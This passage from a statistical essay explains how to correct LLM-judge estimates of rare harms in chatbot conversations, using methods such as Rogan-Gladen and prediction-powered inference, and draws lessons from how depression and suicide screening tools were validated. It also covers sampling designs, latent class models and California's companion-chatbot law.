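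A corrected rate also needs a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for one. When the judge has rated a huge number of conversations, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the calibration set, the smaller sample that people have also labeled. Suppose people read 10,000 harmless conversations from all traffic and find that the judge wrongly flagged five, which makes the estimated specificity 99.95%. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 0.016% to 0.117%, so the corrected rate could be from zero to about 0.07%.

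Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of labels between harmful and harmless conversations. In this example, researchers following their rule would label more than 90 harmless conversations for every harmful one. A validation set filled with severe cases gives a good estimate of sensitivity, but the corrected rate depends mostly on specificity.

### Prediction-powered inference

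Another method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the judge's average error without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. Suppose a company wants to know how many of 100,000 conversations show a fairly common problem.

1. The judge rates all 100,000 and flags 5.0%.
2. People label a random 1,000 of them and find the problem in 30, or 3.0%.
3. The judge had flagged 52 of those 1,000, or 5.2%, so its rate on the sample is 2.2 percentage points too high.
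4. The company subtracts 2.2 points from 5.0% and gets 2.8%.

This works because the 1,000 conversations are a random sample, so the judge's average error on them should be about the same as on the rest. It works however the judge is biased, even if nobody knows why.

The correction may not be worth the effort. Suppose the judge and the human readers flagged 26 of the same conversations in the sample, so the judge raised 26 false alarms and missed four cases. The standard error of the 2.8% estimate is then about 0.54 percentage points, which is no better than using the human labels alone, because the judge adds nearly as much noise as it removes.

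A tuned version, often called PPI++, gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

estimate = human rate in the sample + weight × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's labels track the human ones. Here it is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 2.9% and reduces the standard error to about 0.41 percentage points.

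### When each method fails

The Rogan-Gladen estimator assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in the calibration set as in ordinary traffic. Prediction-powered inference instead assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both, and this error also depends on how common the harm is.

Researchers often add harmful conversations to a calibration set, which can bias prediction-powered inference. Suppose the set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless conversations, and the judge flags 90 of the harmful ones and nothing else. The judge's rate is 45% and the human rate is 50%, so prediction-powered inference would add five points to the observed 0.076% and estimate that about 5% of all conversations are harmful. Rogan-Gladen would give 0.084%, though 100 harmless conversations are far too few to establish the judge's specificity. In simulations by Lee and colleagues,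 Rogan-Gladen was the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the true rate differed between the calibration set and the target data.

If the calibration set is a random sample, prediction-powered inference has the advantage over Rogan-Gladen. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples unless the judge is perfect, and that its tuned version is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no labels. When they estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, the tuned version's 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, while Rogan-Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide, which is nearly useless. However, the judges in that test were poor, and the paper's simulations covered true rates from 10% to 90%.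 If a harm affects 1 conversation in 3,000, a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain no cases, and neither method could estimate the harm's rate well from it.

Both methods can also mislead a company that compares two chatbots. Measuring the judge's errors on one chatbot and reusing them for the other halves the labeling, but it can reverse the ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With shared error rates, the Rogan-Gladen estimates placed Gemma 33 points behind using one judge and 22 points behind using another, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, got the direction right but estimated Gemma's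 lead at about three times its true size.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each model, because corrected estimates become unstable when this figure is small. This is good advice for accuracy tests, but the figure gives little warning of problems when harms are rare. With sensitivity at 90%, it is 0.8995 if specificity is 99.95% and 0.8990 if specificity is 99.9%. Both values are high, but for the same share of flagged conversations, the corrected rate is 0.029% with the first specificity and negative with the second.

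A judge's error rates can also vary with the transcript. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that decided whether AI agents had completed web tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not have caused the whole drop, but a single figure for sensitivity would be wrong for any agent whose records were unusually long. A company could make the same error by measuring its judge's error rates on short chats and then using them to correct results for month-long conversations with a companion app.

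One remedy is to estimate the errors separately for each length, topic and so on, but this soon needs many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided their records into 48 groups and required at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures in each, even 4,800 labels covered only about 80% of the target data. They instead recommend a random audit, in which people label conversations sampled with known probabilities from the traffic the company wants to describe. These labels correct the judge's average error whatever its causes, much as in prediction-powered inference. In a partly simulated test with four agents, a single correction was wrong by as much as 24.5 percentage points, while the audit's average error stayed below 0.3 points.

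### How much labeling a judge can save

A random audit still needs many human labels, and a judge can reduce the number only so far. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no labels and random samples, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than this many labels:

1 ÷ (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels. The paper's best-known result follows from this formula. If a judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the model under test gets a good score, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. For harm labels, where "harmless" is the good score, this limit applies when the judge's errors are at least as common as the harm itself.

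That condition holds in the earlier example, where the judge made 30 errors in a sample with 30 true cases. The formula gives 1.7, so 1,000 labels combined with the judge's ratings are about as informative as 1,700 labels alone.

The same would hold for severe reality distortion potential if the judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95%. The judge would then misclassify about 0.053% of conversations, while only 0.029% would be true cases. To estimate that true rate to within ±50% of its value, people would need to label about 53,000 random conversations without the judge, or about 37,000 with it. The judge would agree with the human readers on more than 99.9% of conversations, but this high agreement wouldn't reduce the labeling much.

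The limit is higher for a more accurate judge. Dorner and colleagues show that if errors are a tenth as common as harms, for example, each label could be worth up to 20. But in their own tests on question answering and chatbot comparisons, each label was usually worth less than two, except when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The limit assumes that people label a random sample of conversations. A company can do better by using the judge's ratings to choose which conversations people read.

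### Reading only the flagged conversations

The simplest way to use the ratings is to have people read only the conversations the judge flagged. This shows how many of the flags are correct, but not how many harmful conversations the judge missed. Medical statisticians call this partial verification.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to label how people responded to chatbots' answers in 489,283 exchanges, for example by asking for evidence ("checking") or disputing the answer ("challenging"). One person reviewed 200 replies with each of these labels, without seeing the labels, and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones. Biswas and Lin state that they can't estimate the classifier's recall from this sample, and that nobody has measured how well two human coders would agree. They propose a further study in which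 at least two people label replies from both inside and outside each category.

The reviewer also examined 200 replies the classifier had labeled "accepting" and disagreed with 19% of those labels. The published figures don't show what the correct labels would have been. If all the mislabeled replies were really checks or challenges, the classifier would have missed about a third of all checks and challenges.

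Reading a sample of unflagged conversations solves the problem in principle, but a small sample is almost useless when the harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and the judge flags 60 of those and 40 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 99,860 | 99,900 |

People read all 100 flagged conversations and a random 1,000 of the others. On average, those 1,000 contain only 0.4 of the 40 missed cases, and there is a 67% chance that they contain none. The judge's estimated sensitivity would then be 100%, although its true sensitivity is 60%. If people found one missed case, it would stand for about 100 in the full set, and the estimate would be 38%.

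With a larger sample, the company can estimate sensitivity by giving each conversation the right weight. Suppose that people read 20,000 unflagged conversations and find eight missed cases. Simply pooling everything they read gives a sensitivity of 60 ÷ (60 + 8), or 88%. This is too high because they read every flagged conversation but only a fifth of the others. The Begg-Greenes correction, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983, scales the eight cases up to the full set:

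sensitivity = harmful flagged ÷ (harmful flagged + all unflagged × harmful share of the unflagged sample)

Reviewers found eight harmful conversations among the 20,000 unflagged ones they read, a rate of 0.04%. Applying that rate to all 99,900 unflagged conversations gives about 40 missed cases, so the judge caught an estimated 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 60%, of the harmful conversations. The correction assumes that, among conversations with the same judge label, the choice of which to read is unrelated to whether they are harmful. If reviewers had picked unflagged conversations that looked suspicious, the eight cases would represent far fewer than 40.

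### Sampling by the judge's score

Reviewers can concentrate on suspicious conversations if they record the probability of selecting each conversation for review. Suppose the judge rated 1,900 of the unflagged conversations "moderate", and these contain 30 of the 40 missed cases. The other 98,000 contain only ten. If people read 500 from each group, they should find about eight missed cases among the moderate ones, compared with 0.4 in a simple random sample of 1,000 from all the unflagged conversations. Because people read 500 of the 1,900 moderate conversations, each case found there represents 3.8 cases, which gives an estimate of about 30 missed cases in that group.

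The large group is still a problem because any case found there would stand for 196 conversations. If people found none, the group could still contain almost 600 harmful conversations by the rule of three. This kind of sampling makes it much easier to show that a judge misses many cases than that it misses few.

Pinterest's system works similarly. It samples content for labeling in proportion to how many people saw it and how risky an older safety model rates it, then weights each item to undo the uneven sampling. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. The score never serves as a label, and even low-scoring content can be selected, so if the safety model gets worse, the estimates become less precise but not biased.

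A company shouldn't rely too heavily on the risk score. In a simulation, using the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval nearly three times wider again. A few low-scoring items then carried very large weights, like the case that stands for 196 conversations.

### When there are no true labels

Sometimes a company has no trustworthy labels, perhaps because its privacy rules prevent people from reading conversations. If it has ratings from several different judges, it can use latent class models to estimate both the true rate of harmful conversations and each judge's errors from the pattern of agreement among the judges.

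Whether we can estimate the true rate and the judges' accuracy without true labels depends partly on whether the data provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Three judges who each answer yes or no can produce eight combinations of answers. The shares of these combinations add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are the true rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

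| Ratings available | Independent numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one group of conversations | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two groups | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one group | 15 | 9 |

Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a method in 1980 for estimating the error rates of two tests without true labels, using results from two groups. The groups must have different true rates, and each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both. A company could use conversations about relationships and conversations about spirituality as the two groups, but its judges' sensitivity and specificity would probably differ between the two topics.

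With three judges, one group is enough if their errors are independent. This means that among harmless conversations, knowing that one judge raised a false alarm says nothing about whether another did, and likewise for missed cases among the harmful ones. Any tendency of two judges to flag the same conversations must then come from real harm. Ameur and colleagues give the algebra. The covariance between two judges' flags, which measures how much they go together, is:

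covariance = true rate × (1 − true rate) × quality of the first judge × quality of the second

A judge's "quality" here means its sensitivity + specificity − 1. With three judges, each of the three pairs gives one equation, based on how that pair's flags vary together. A fourth equation comes from how all three judges' flags vary together. We can solve these four equations for the four unknowns, which are the true rate and the three qualities. We can then use each judge's overall flag rate to separate its quality into sensitivity and specificity.

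Language models don't make independent errors, though. Suppose a million conversations include 300 that are truly harmful and 700 harmless role-plays about harm. Each of three judges flags a random 80% of each kind and nothing else. A latent class model would estimate that 0.1% of conversations are harmful and that every judge has 80% sensitivity and perfect specificity. The true rate is 0.03%. The model would fit the data perfectly, and adding a fourth judge with the same weakness wouldn't reveal the mistake.

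LLM judges can share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such overlap to similar training data, architectures and prompts. Running one model several times doesn't avoid the problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), repeated answers about the same item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt tested, which made a standard latent class model biased and overconfident.

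Researchers can build some dependence between the judges' errors into the model, but then they need to know how strong it is, and they can't estimate that from three judges' ratings. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows any form of dependence, so it gives only a range of possible rates. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the latent class estimate rose from about 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more dependent. With human labels for a random 10% of cases, the error never exceeded 1 point. Errors of this size are far larger than the rates at issue here, but the comparison favors collecting at least some human labels. Latent class estimates are better suited to checking how much an answer depends on the choice of judges.

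### The reference is still a person reading a transcript

Except for latent class models, all these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues define a response as correct if people judge it to be correct. But human readers also have a sensitivity and a specificity, and when harms are rare, their false alarms are as damaging as the judge's. If 0.029% of conversations are truly harmful, and careful readers catch all of them but wrongly flag 0.02% of the rest, perfectly correcting the judge to match their labels will give an estimate of 0.049%. More labels from the same readers will make that estimate more precise but no closer to 0.029%.

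Latent class models do not rely on human readers, but they estimate whatever the judges have in common, which may be harm or alarming language.

Even readers who made no mistakes would see only the transcripts, so a correction based on their judgments can recover the labels they would have given all the conversations, but not what happened to the users.

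## What clinical screening tools show about validation

Clinicians have long used short tests to screen for depression and suicide risk. Researchers usually check the depression tests against interviews with patients, and the suicide risk tests against what later happens to patients, rather than relying only on a reader's opinion of a text. The depression tests have done much better in these checks, mainly because detecting a common condition that someone has now is easier than predicting a rare event.

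### A questionnaire checked against an interview

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) asks how often each of nine symptoms of depression has bothered a person in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 10 or more suggests possible major depression. A clinician should then assess the person properly.

*Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019) combined the individual records of 17,357 people from 58 studies. Everyone had filled in the PHQ-9 and had a diagnostic interview within two weeks. According to the interviews, 2,312 of them had major depression. The questionnaire's accuracy at the cut-off of 10 depended on the kind of interview, as the table shows.

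| Interview used as the reference standard | Participants | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semistructured: a clinician asks follow-up questions and uses judgment | 6,725 | 88% | 85% |
| Fully structured: an interviewer without clinical training reads a script | 7,680 | 70% | 84% |
| MINI: a short scripted interview that deliberately casts a wide net | 2,952 | 77% | 87% |

The PHQ-9 is the same in every row, yet its sensitivity varies by 18 percentage points. Levis and colleagues think the interviews explain much of the gap, although the studies also involved different people. Scripted interviews may diagnose depression in some people with few symptoms, and the PHQ-9 then appears to have missed them. Similarly, an LLM judge could look much better when psychiatrists provide the reference labels than when crowd workers do.

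Even the best diagnostic interview is an imperfect reference. When clinicians repeated the most common semistructured interview about nine days later, the two diagnoses agreed with a kappa of 0.74. A widely used scripted interview, repeated after two days, had a kappa of only 0.52.

*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) expanded the earlier dataset to 100 studies and 44,503 people. Compared with semistructured interviews, the questionnaire had a sensitivity and specificity of 85% each, consistent with the earlier result.

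With the 2019 estimates and a depression rate of 14%, the positive predictive value is 49%, so about half of the people who score 10 or more do not have major depression. This is acceptable when a positive result leads only to a conversation with a doctor. But if a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity screened chatbot conversations for a harm that affected 1 in 1,000 of them, only about 0.6% of its flags would be correct.

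This kind of study could be a good model for validating a label such as "severe vulnerability". A clinician could interview consenting users within a few days of a conversation, without seeing the transcript or the label, and nobody would have to wait years for outcomes.

### Cut-offs chosen after seeing the data

A low PHQ-9 cut-off catches nearly everyone with depression but also flags many people without it. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 15 lowers sensitivity from 98% to 56% and raises specificity from 55% to 96%. Researchers often try every cut-off on their data, pick the one with the highest value of sensitivity + specificity − 1, and report its accuracy on the same data. This makes the test look more accurate than it is, because the best-scoring cut-off usually did well partly by chance.

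*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by treating the 44,503 people as a whole population and simulating small studies with repeated samples from it. The best cut-off varied from sample to sample, and the reported sensitivity was too high, especially in the smaller samples. An earlier, similar experiment used a postnatal depression questionnaire. In samples of 100 people, the "best" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17, and sensitivity was too high by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 1 point in samples of 1,000.

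Real validation studies are often small. A review of 172 studies of depression screening tools found a median of 194 participants, about 20 of whom had depression. Three-quarters of the studies found that a cut-off other than the standard one performed best, and 40% of those recommended using the new cut-off.

Choosing a prompt for an LLM judge creates the same problem. Suppose researchers write 12 prompts, each of which would match human raters 75% of the time in the long run, and test them on the same 50 conversations. If the prompts make independent errors, the best one will match the raters on about 85% of those conversations on average. Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing a prompt on one set of conversations and reporting its accuracy on another, which SAFE-Teen's researchers didn't do.

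The usual formula for choosing a cut-off is also unsuitable for rare harms, because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, raising sensitivity by one point catches 10 more harmful conversations, while raising specificity by one point prevents 9,990 false alarms.

### Predicting a rare event

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale uses direct questions about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts. According to *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, the scale's screening version has up to seven questions, beginning with whether the person has wished to be dead in the past month. A "yes" to any question about recent suicidal thoughts usually counts as a positive result.

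Researchers can check within days whether screening answers match a clinician's interview, but they have to follow people over time to learn whether the answers predict suicide. *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version* (Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues, 2022) compared psychiatric emergency patients' answers with suicides within a week, a month and a year. *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours* (Lindh, Waern and colleagues, 2018) studied 804 Swedish adults who had sought emergency psychiatric care after harming themselves. The pediatric review describes the evidence on the Columbia scale's measurement properties as mixed. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* summarizes a study of other scales at several hospitals, in which most did no better than the clinician's or the patient's own estimate of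 risk, and some did considerably worse.

Statistical models based on health records use far more information than a short scale does. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports on one that scored visits to mental health specialists. Its area under the curve (AUC) for suicide within 90 days was 0.861. This means that a randomly chosen visit followed by a suicide in that period would score higher than one that wasn't about 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

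The model discriminates well in this sense, but only 0.26% of patients with scores in the top 5% died by suicide within 90 days. In 100,000 visits, the model would flag 5,000, and a suicide would follow about 13 of them. Another 14 suicides would follow visits it did not flag. The AUC does not reflect this because it compares one case with one non-case, while in the clinic there are thousands of non-cases for each case.

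*Prediction of suicide attempts using clinician assessment, patient self-report* shows the reverse pattern in an emergency department. Its best one-month model had a lower AUC, 0.77, but 30.7% of the patients it placed in the highest-risk quarter attempted suicide within a month. The figures imply that about 12% of all the patients did. The model's predictions could be more useful despite its worse discrimination because the event was much more common, and because the model predicted attempts, most of which are not fatal.

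Models that predict suicide deaths typically have a very low positive predictive value. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 17 models and found that the value was below 1% for most of them.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* that newer machine learning models are still too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first. They reviewed 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of people over time, the models flagged 45% of the people who later died by suicide, with a specificity of 95%. The reviewers estimated a positive predictive value of 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm that led to hospital treatment.

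I think the 6% figure is too high for most settings. It is based on 0.7% of people dying by suicide. That average includes two Danish studies in which suicides made up about 5% of the records, because the studies kept only a sample of the people who had not died. In three of the four largest studies of suicide, the positive predictive value was 0.3%.

Spittal and colleagues also calculated how a single model would perform in different groups. They used a likelihood ratio of 10, which is slightly better than the models' average. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity).

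| Event within a year | How common it is | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Repeated self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

A company that screens all its users is closest to the first row. Prediction is even harder if the company wants to know who is in danger on a given day, because an event is rarer over a day than over a year. Among people leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. For a model with a likelihood ratio of 20, the shorter period reduces the positive predictive value from 58% to 30%.

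### Clear cases and ordinary ones

A test usually looks more accurate when researchers try it only on people who are obviously ill or obviously well than it does in ordinary use, where many people are somewhere in between. Epidemiologists call this a spectrum effect.

In the review by Spittal and colleagues, models for predicting self-harm had an AUC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82% in case-control studies, which compare people selected because they have harmed themselves with a separate group who haven't. In studies that followed whole groups, the AUC was 0.80 and the sensitivity was 46%. The gap is large, but the comparison isn't exact because the two kinds of study used different patients and models.

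Case-control studies also inflate the positive predictive value, because the researchers decide how common the event is in the sample. One study in the review, Cansel and colleagues (2023), compared patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Of the people its model flagged, 83.5% had attempted suicide, but so had 45% of the whole sample. If the rate had been 2.1%, the average in the review's follow-up studies of self-harm, only about 12% of the flags would have been correct.

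Conversation labels seem very likely to have spectrum effects. Suppose a judge catches 95% of conversations in which the chatbot plainly confirms a delusion, but only 40% of those in which it confirms one subtly. If 80% of the harmful conversations in a validation set are plain cases, the measured sensitivity will be 84%. If only 20% of the harmful conversations in ordinary traffic are plain cases, the true sensitivity there will be 51%. A company that used the 84% figure in the Rogan-Gladen correction would underestimate the true rate of harmful conversations by about 40%, even if the judge raised no false alarms.

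Levis, Benedetti and Thombs found that the PHQ-9's accuracy did not change significantly when they excluded everyone who might already have had a diagnosis or been in treatment. A spectrum effect might have been expected, because many PHQ-9 studies included such patients and they might have been easier to detect.

### Whether to act on a risk score

*Self-harm* (2022), guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment or leave the hospital. It also tells them not to sort people into low, medium and high overall risk for these purposes. It says clinicians should instead assess what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

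The review of machine learning models supports this advice in one respect. The models missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died, so a hospital that treated only the high-risk group would turn away most of those it wanted to help. Spittal and colleagues recommend that every patient treated for self-harm receive an assessment of their needs and effective aftercare. A hospital can do this, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't assess them all.

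Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that NICE's advice goes further than its evidence. The evidence review included only two studies, both comparing how well different kinds of staff judged risk. Neither tested whether using a tool affected self-harm. The committee relied mainly on its own experience, including a concern that hospitals would use low scores to deny care. Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that this could happen but point out that nobody has shown it happens more often with tools than without them. Fazel helped develop some of these tools, which is a reason for caution, but their account of the missing evidence seems fair. They also oppose using the tools before researchers have tested their effects on patients.

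Another objection is that a low positive predictive value matters less when the help is cheap. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021), Ross, Zuromski and colleagues calculated how accurate a prediction would have to be to justify two kinds of help in the United States. They assumed that a safety plan with a few follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 a year, would reduce suicide attempts by 17%, and that cognitive behavioral therapy, which cost $1,088, would reduce them by 53%. They counted a program as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

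To be cost-effective, the phone calls needed a positive predictive value of 0.8% for suicide attempts, and therapy needed 1.7%. Suppose a clinic flags 1,000 people at 0.8%. About eight would attempt suicide within a year without help, and the calls would prevent one or two of those attempts. The program would cost about $172,000, including a $76 assessment for each person. That is a high cost per prevented attempt, but some of the attempts would have been fatal, and hospital care for the others is expensive.

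The argument is stronger still for a message with a hotline number, which costs a chatbot company almost nothing to show. As a rough rule, acting on a flag is worthwhile if:

positive predictive value × benefit to a person at risk > (1 − positive predictive value) × harm to a person not at risk

At a positive predictive value of 0.26%, there are 384 false alarms for each correct flag. That many could still be acceptable if a flag triggers a hotline message, but probably not if it triggers a police visit.

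But Ross and colleagues took their 17% from nine randomized trials in which people received postcards, phone calls or visits from nurses. A message on a screen may have a much smaller effect. It also reaches only the people the classifier flags, so a company should probably make crisis support easy to find for everyone.

### What the checklists ask for

Medical researchers have two widely used checklists for studies of test accuracy. STARD lists what a published report should contain, such as how the researchers recruited participants, whether they fixed the cut-off in advance, and the numbers of correct and incorrect results. QUADAS-2 helps reviewers decide whether a study's design is likely to have biased its results. It has four parts, which this table applies to Anthropic's check of its disempowerment judge on 50 conversations.

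| Part of QUADAS-2 | Main questions | Anthropic's check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | Did the researchers use a random or consecutive sample and avoid a case-control design? | No. They oversampled severe conversations from those that users had rated. |
| Index test (the test under study) | Did they fix the cut-off in advance and apply the test without knowing the true answer? | Partly. The judge didn't see the human labels, but the researchers chose between two judges on the same 50 conversations. |
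| Reference standard | Is it likely to be correct? | Unclear. One person labeled the transcripts. |
| Flow and timing | Did everyone get both the test and the reference standard, at a suitable interval? | Yes, for a claim about the transcript. A claim about later harm would need follow-up. |

Many clinical studies also fall short of these standards. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and rated only three as having a low risk of bias, with 26 at high risk and 24 unclear. Researchers reported following STARD or TRIPOD (a similar checklist for prediction models) in only nine of the 53. The reviewers also had to exclude 48 other studies that didn't publish enough data. These studies most likely left out the counts of correct and incorrect predictions.

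If AI companies published those counts, readers could recalculate the positive predictive value for whatever base rate they think is realistic.

### Whether screening improves health

Even an accurate test may not make anyone healthier. Researchers test whether it does in screening trials, in which they randomly assign people to be screened or not and later compare the health of the two groups.

The PHQ-9 shows why such trials are necessary. In primary care, where it is most accurate, Levis, Benedetti and Thombs estimated a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 88% and a depression rate of 12%. Among 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag about 113 people and wrongly flag 106. Suppose that doctors already knew about 60 of the 113, that half of the other 53 accepted treatment, and that treatment helped one in five of those. Screening would then help about five people and would require 219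 further assessments. These three assumptions are invented, but they show how much of the benefit depends on what happens after the test.

The United States recommends screening for depression in primary care, while national guidelines in Canada and the United Kingdom advise against routine screening. All three countries have access to the same evidence on the accuracy of the screening tools. The Canadian and British guidelines cite a lack of good trials showing that screening helps, and concerns about false positives, overdiagnosis and cost. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs call for trials designed to settle whether screening helps.

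Suicide prediction is further behind. Spittal and colleagues assessed the machine learning models against 12 principles for a good screening program. The models met one principle, which is that researchers understand how common the problem is and whom it affects. They partly met another, which is that there is an agreed response to a positive result. They didn't meet the principle that the benefits should outweigh the harms.

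Some trials have begun. Seyedsalehi and Fazel describe one in the United States that will compare suicide attempts with and without a prediction model in mental health clinics. It uses a stepped-wedge design, in which all clinics eventually adopt the model, at different, randomly chosen times. Another trial tested how well a computer system prompted clinicians to assess patients in person, which is only an early step toward preventing suicide.

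AI companies could test new safeguards with a stepped-wedge design. They often release features gradually, so they could choose at random which regions or groups of users get an alert first. Everyone would eventually get the alert, and the company could compare users who had it with those still waiting. The company would still need a way to measure how users in both groups were doing.

### Automated screening of text

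The closest clinical equivalent to an LLM judge is software that reads free text in health records, and the review by Spittal and colleagues includes several examples. Bittar and colleagues (2019) used such software to identify patients treated for self-harm, with a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 90%. Martinez-Romo and colleagues (2025) used a newer language model and reported a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 97%. Both studies compared selected cases with controls, so spectrum effects may have inflated the results. The software also read records kept by health services, in which a professional may already have recorded that the patient was suicidal.

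None of the 53 studies screened social media posts, crisis-line messages or school accounts. The reviewers searched eight databases for machine learning studies that used suicide or hospital-treated self-harm as the outcome, so studies that test the screening of such text against these outcomes are probably rare. Many systems may monitor such text, but how many messages they flag, or how often staff agree with the flags, doesn't show whether they identify the people who go on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

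The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Companion chatbots are those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide-related content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

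The law doesn't define that phrase, which could mean anything from a classifier with a published validation study to a list of keywords that a clinician approved. But suicidal ideation is a current state, so the PHQ-9 study is the right example to follow. A company could ask consenting users the Columbia questions soon after a conversation and see how often its classifier agreed with the answers. It wouldn't have to show that the classifier predicts suicide.

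From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish data from the reports. Readers could easily misinterpret these numbers. For example, two companies might each have a million users, 1,000 of whom express suicidal thoughts, and each might refer every flagged user once.

| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
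| Company A | 90% | 0.5% | about 5,900 |
| Company B | 50% | 0.05% | about 1,000 |

Company A would appear to have six times as many suicidal users, although the true number is the same. It also reaches 400 more of the people who need help. A newspaper that ranked companies by referrals would encourage them to use less sensitive classifiers.

An earlier draft of the law might have produced better information. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred and to undergo regular outside audits, neither of which the final law requires. More measurement would have had a drawback for privacy, however. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that even the final version may lead operators to analyze and keep sensitive information about users' mental health, which could conflict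 with their privacy obligations.

### A transcript is not a questionnaire

Everyone who takes the PHQ-9 gets the same nine questions, so a clinician can see when an answer is missing and ask again. Chatbot users talk about whatever they like, so nobody can tell whether a user skipped a question or it never came up.

The chatbot also influences what users reveal. Suppose 1,000 users with suicidal thoughts talk to each of two chatbots. When someone sounds hopeless, the first chatbot gently asks about it, and 60% of its users disclose their suicidal thoughts. The second changes the subject, and only 30% disclose. A judge that catches 90% of disclosures will flag 540 users of the first chatbot and 270 of the second, so the first will seem to have twice as many suicidal users even though it handles distress better.

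The PHQ-9's accuracy changed little when Negeri and colleagues added 42 studies, partly because the questions had stayed the same. A transcript classifier's input changes whenever the company releases a new chatbot, so last year's validation study may be a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy on this year's conversations.

The chatbot can also change the condition that the classifier is meant to measure. Filling in a questionnaire probably has little effect on a person's depression, but an hour with a chatbot might calm someone down or strengthen a delusion. If a user seems desperate at the start of a transcript and hopeful at the end, a clinician who interviews them the next day may find no sign of a crisis. The classifier could then be marked wrong even if it was right about the first half of the conversation.

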